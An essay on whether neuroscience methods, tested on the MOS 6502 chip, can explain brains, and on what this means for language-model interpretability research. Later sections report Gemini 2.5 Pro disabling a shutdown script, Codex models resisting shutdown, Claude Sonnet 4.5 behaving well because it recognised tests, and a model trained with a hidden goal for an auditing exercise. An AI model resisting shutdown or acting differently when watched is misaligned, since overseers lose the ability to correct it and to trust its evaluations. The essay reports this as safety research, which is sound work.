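Shared recordings and programs make analysis easier, but that only helps if the analyses can explain how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods by applying them to a computer chip that engineers already understood completely.

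"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" responded to a popular belief in neuroscience that the field mainly lacks data, and that larger datasets and better algorithms will bring fundamental insights. Anyone with the right training can check such an insight against the right answer in a chip, but nobody can do so in a brain.

### Neuroscience methods on a video-game chip

The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The Visual6502 group had photographed it under a microscope, traced its wiring and built a simulation. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to record all 3,510 transistors while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as a behaviour and each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike.

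In one experiment, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Forcing a transistor on made no difference for 1,565 of them, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped just one game for 186. A neuroscientist who saw the same pattern in neurons might conclude that some of those 186 were specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that many programs use.

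Their other analyses included these:

| Analysis | Result | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types, including one that stores values | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed tuned to particular brightnesses | The examples had no direct role in setting the brightness |
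| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms that looked like those of a brain | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Several real influences between parts of the chip | It missed an obvious one in Pitfall |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

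The methods revealed real structure in the chip, but not the account an engineering student learns, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and memory stores, and the chip reads and carries out one instruction after another. Jonas and Kording concluded that current methods may fail to produce a meaningful understanding of the brain, however much data researchers collect.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they applied classic methods naively, and that the chip only started the games, with no one playing them. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that someone who knew processors contain adders could have searched for one. They recommend testing new methods on chips before trusting them on brains.

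They write that their own study would have been impossible without the Visual6502 wiring diagram, which another group produced. Their argument is therefore a reason not to expect data and standard analyses to produce explanations by themselves, but it is no reason to stop sharing them.

### Is a chip a fair stand-in for a brain?

Jonas and Kording posted a first version of their paper in May 2016, and Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* collected reactions to it. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between brain and chip "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a brain can respond differently to the same situation, has spare circuits that take over when others fail, and changes its wiring as it learns. He saw no reason to expect the same methods to work on both, because evolution shaped the brain over millions of years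 while a small team designed the chip.

Several of these differences should make the chip easier to study than a brain. The chip has one type of component, always gives the same response, and allows any experiment. It also lacks the spare circuits that make it harder to learn what a brain region does by damaging it. But a method could still suit brains better than chips. Jonas and Kording concede that studying what individual neurons respond to is arguably more reasonable than doing the same with transistors, because brain areas are more strongly modular, though they suspect that this modularity may be an illusion.

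*Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (Chirimuuta, 2022) gives a reason for the same suspicion, though it does not discuss the chip study. Evolution often adapts an old part to a new function, so a brain may not divide into the neat modules that an engineer would design. If so, the brain will be even harder to analyze than the chip.

*Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, objects to any attempt to reverse-engineer the brain, and lists Jonas and Kording among those who treat reverse engineering as a method. It argues that reverse engineering makes sense only for things that somebody engineered. If this is right, a method that passed the chip test might still fail on a brain. This weakens the case for testing methods on chips, but it doesn't show that the methods that failed the test are sound.

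Others were more favourable. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said the paper put into words something most thoughtful people believed but had not said out loud. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute, which had just released its first Observatory data, thought the paper sent a "good message of humility".

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, asked whether disabling components one at a time was part of the problem. They studied a small artificial network that averaged 337 points at Space Invaders, compared with 148 for random moves. Removing a unit called neuron 0 had little effect, but removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single change.

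They then removed many combinations of components and calculated each component's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Suppose either of two units is enough for a network to score 100. Removing one leaves the score at 100, so each seems useless. If the units are instead added to an empty network in random order, whichever comes first contributes 100 and the other contributes nothing. Each unit's Shapley value is its average contribution, 50.

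Neuron 0 was the most important unit in the network by this measure. The method takes a lot of computation because 30 components have more than a billion possible combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag tested a random sample. The ranking did not show what the important parts did, so they had to examine the network itself, and found that the connections by which two units inhibited themselves and each other mattered most.

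The chip study shows that standard methods can give plausible but misleading answers even with complete data, though it cannot establish how often this happens in brain research.

### What sharing has achieved in neuroscience

Evidence supports several benefits of shared resources. Common tools can expose errors. The International Brain Laboratory found the gaps in Kilosort's output because it had run the same program on hundreds of recordings. Public data also make it easier to enter the field. Researchers at dozens of institutions have published analyses of the Allen surveys without making the recordings themselves.

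Some results would have been out of reach for a single laboratory. It took ten laboratories to measure how much recordings vary from one laboratory to another. Kilosort's developers needed a large public collection to find enough examples of drift for their simulations.

None of this fully answers Jonas and Kording. One standard they consider is that we understand a brain region when we can describe its inputs, outputs and workings accurately enough to replace it with an artificial part. The findings from the Allen surveys fall far short of that standard, though some have helped researchers choose between explanations. Schneider and colleagues, for instance, found support in the survey data for their account of shared rhythms, but needed a new experiment to test it.

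There is much stronger evidence that sharing produces new analyses and better tools than that it produces explanations of how the brain computes. But its contribution to explanations is hard to judge, because nobody knows which ones researchers would have found without the shared data.

### Does the chip study apply to language models?

Interpretability researchers use some of the same methods as neuroscientists. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to an established method for analysing brain scans. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), leading interpretability researchers have sometimes called their field the neuroscience of artificial neural networks, and early studies of image-recognition models could be seen as repeating decades-old work on the visual system.

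Jonas and Kording's warnings therefore apply to interpretability research to some extent. A transistor could seem tuned to a pixel's brightness without helping to set it, much as dictionary features in AxBench could detect a concept but did little to steer the model.

A language model also resembles both the chip and the brain, because people design its layers and the way it learns, but training determines its billions of parameters. Chirimuuta points out that self-organising networks lack the transparency of machines designed part by part. An interpretability researcher can't assume that a model contains an equivalent of the chip's adder.

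### Models that go out of date

The mouse visual cortex has not changed since the Allen surveys, and researchers were still publishing analyses of the 2019 recordings this year. Language models change much faster. Seventeen months after releasing dictionaries for Gemma 2, Google released a new set for Gemma 3, and Neuronpedia now hosts some for Gemma 4.

Gemma 2 remains available, so old results can still be checked. The problem is whether they tell anyone much about newer models.

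Some evidence suggests that dictionaries can carry over between closely related models. Gemma Scope 2, for instance, adapted its base-model dictionaries to the chat versions. But a base model and its chat version share the same structure and most of their training, so this is little evidence that dictionaries will carry over to the next generation of models. Software such as TransformerLens carries over more easily, as long as somebody maintains its adapters.

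In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says that much of what the community does "doesn't transfer well", though it gives no measurements. The team suggests prioritizing topics that have stayed relevant for years and across different model designs, such as superposition, in which a model represents more properties than its activations have dimensions.

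The team expects most studies of current models to be useful mainly as tests of methods. It used a sparse autoencoder to find that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. It valued this result less for what it showed about hallucination than as evidence that dictionaries learned this way can lead to unexpected discoveries. On this view, interpretability research can accumulate methods even if many of its facts about particular models go out of date.

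The speed of change also affects what researchers choose to work on. The team advises them to watch for new kinds of model, because less explored settings offer easier discoveries. This advice makes sense for an individual, but if everyone followed it, few people would return to correct or extend work on older models.

### Cheap and repeatable experiments

Complete recordings and exact repetition are not enough by themselves, since Jonas and Kording had both with their chip.

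Interpretability researchers do have more control over the task. Jonas and Kording wanted to make the chip repeat one operation, but they had only three games to run on it. Someone studying a language model can use activation patching to isolate the effect of changing one name in a prompt. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) acknowledges "major disanalogies" between nervous systems and artificial networks, but describes experiments on both as having a similar aim, to reveal the mechanisms behind behaviour.

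Quick experiments can also mislead. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that changing one element at a time gave biased results even in a tiny network. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, patching one connection at a time did poorly at recovering a known circuit. Testing every combination of features is infeasible in a dictionary of 16,384.

Sometimes a simple experiment makes specialised tools unnecessary. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems on a computer, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Examining the activations of such a large model required a lot of resources, so the team read its written reasoning first.

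The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. The researchers found this without using a dictionary of features or a hook into the model's activations.

### Closed models

Another group, Palisade, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team speculated that models specialised for coding might treat the script as a puzzle, but it could not investigate further because their parameters were not public.

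Companies can examine their own closed models. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

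The DeepMind team considers this a clear success for interpretability. The team acknowledges that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused some of the bad behaviour, but doesn't think this happened. An outside group would need access to the model's activations to check.

Any laboratory with the money and permission can record from a mouse, whereas only the owners of the strongest closed models, and people they give access to, can study those models' internals. Outsiders can use the same methods on open-weight models, but they can't test whether a particular result also holds for a closed model.

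### Should researchers aim for understanding or for results?

The DeepMind team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole models. It now judges its work by "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for a larger safety goal. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, also argued for this approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He created TransformerLens, so his views on shared tools deserve some weight.

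The team's main evidence is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. For months, the team measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features. The reconstructions improved, but the researchers couldn't say what that allowed anyone to do. They learned more from testing dictionary-based probes, which gave disappointing results.

The team scaled back its work on dictionaries because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment. It still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody has thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. If researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends making a set of examples for that purpose. It would welcome new infrastructure and datasets, provided researchers have first identified a problem that these would solve.

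One commenter objected that the most important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for. The team replies in its post that this might be true and that its members disagree about how much undirected research to do, but it thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer such work. Another commenter had doubted the older approach for years and thought its disappointing results were foreseeable.

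*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the new yardstick. Under the pragmatic approach, interpretability methods take extra effort but have to compete with simpler methods that never look inside the model. The work that survives is "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". Researchers can change a model's behaviour without being able to explain it, but reconstruction accuracy, the old yardstick, was no better a measure of understanding.

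A test can also measure understanding more directly. Sam Marks and others trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked researchers who did not know the goal to find it. Much like the chip Jonas and Kording studied, the model is a complicated system in which somebody knows the answer. The DeepMind team praises the experiment but notes that the researchers also received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. Some researchers could therefore succeed by searching the text, which might not work on a model with a real hidden goal.

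Both sides argue mainly from experience and individual cases, and neither gives a count of how often later interpretability research has built on earlier results or tools.

### Can a common tool narrow research?

If everyone has the same dataset or program, people may begin to favour the questions it can answer. The convenience of the Allen surveys, for example, may lead people to study passive vision rather than decisions. But the surveys also led several groups to study the hippocampus, which was outside the original plan, so shared data can widen the range of questions.

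In interpretability, the clearest candidate is the sparse autoencoder. The DeepMind team says the field put considerable effort into sparse autoencoders, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts. When Anthropic needed such a direction to stop Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, they did no better than simple steering.

A popular tool can also influence the tests that researchers use to judge it. AxBench drew its concepts from Neuronpedia, so it has the same emphasis on particular words over abstract ideas.

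These examples are consistent with narrowing, but they don't prove that sharing caused it. Researchers may have concentrated on sparse autoencoders because the early results looked promising, and might have done so even without public dictionaries. Google DeepMind's investment in Gemma Scope also didn't keep its researchers committed to the method.
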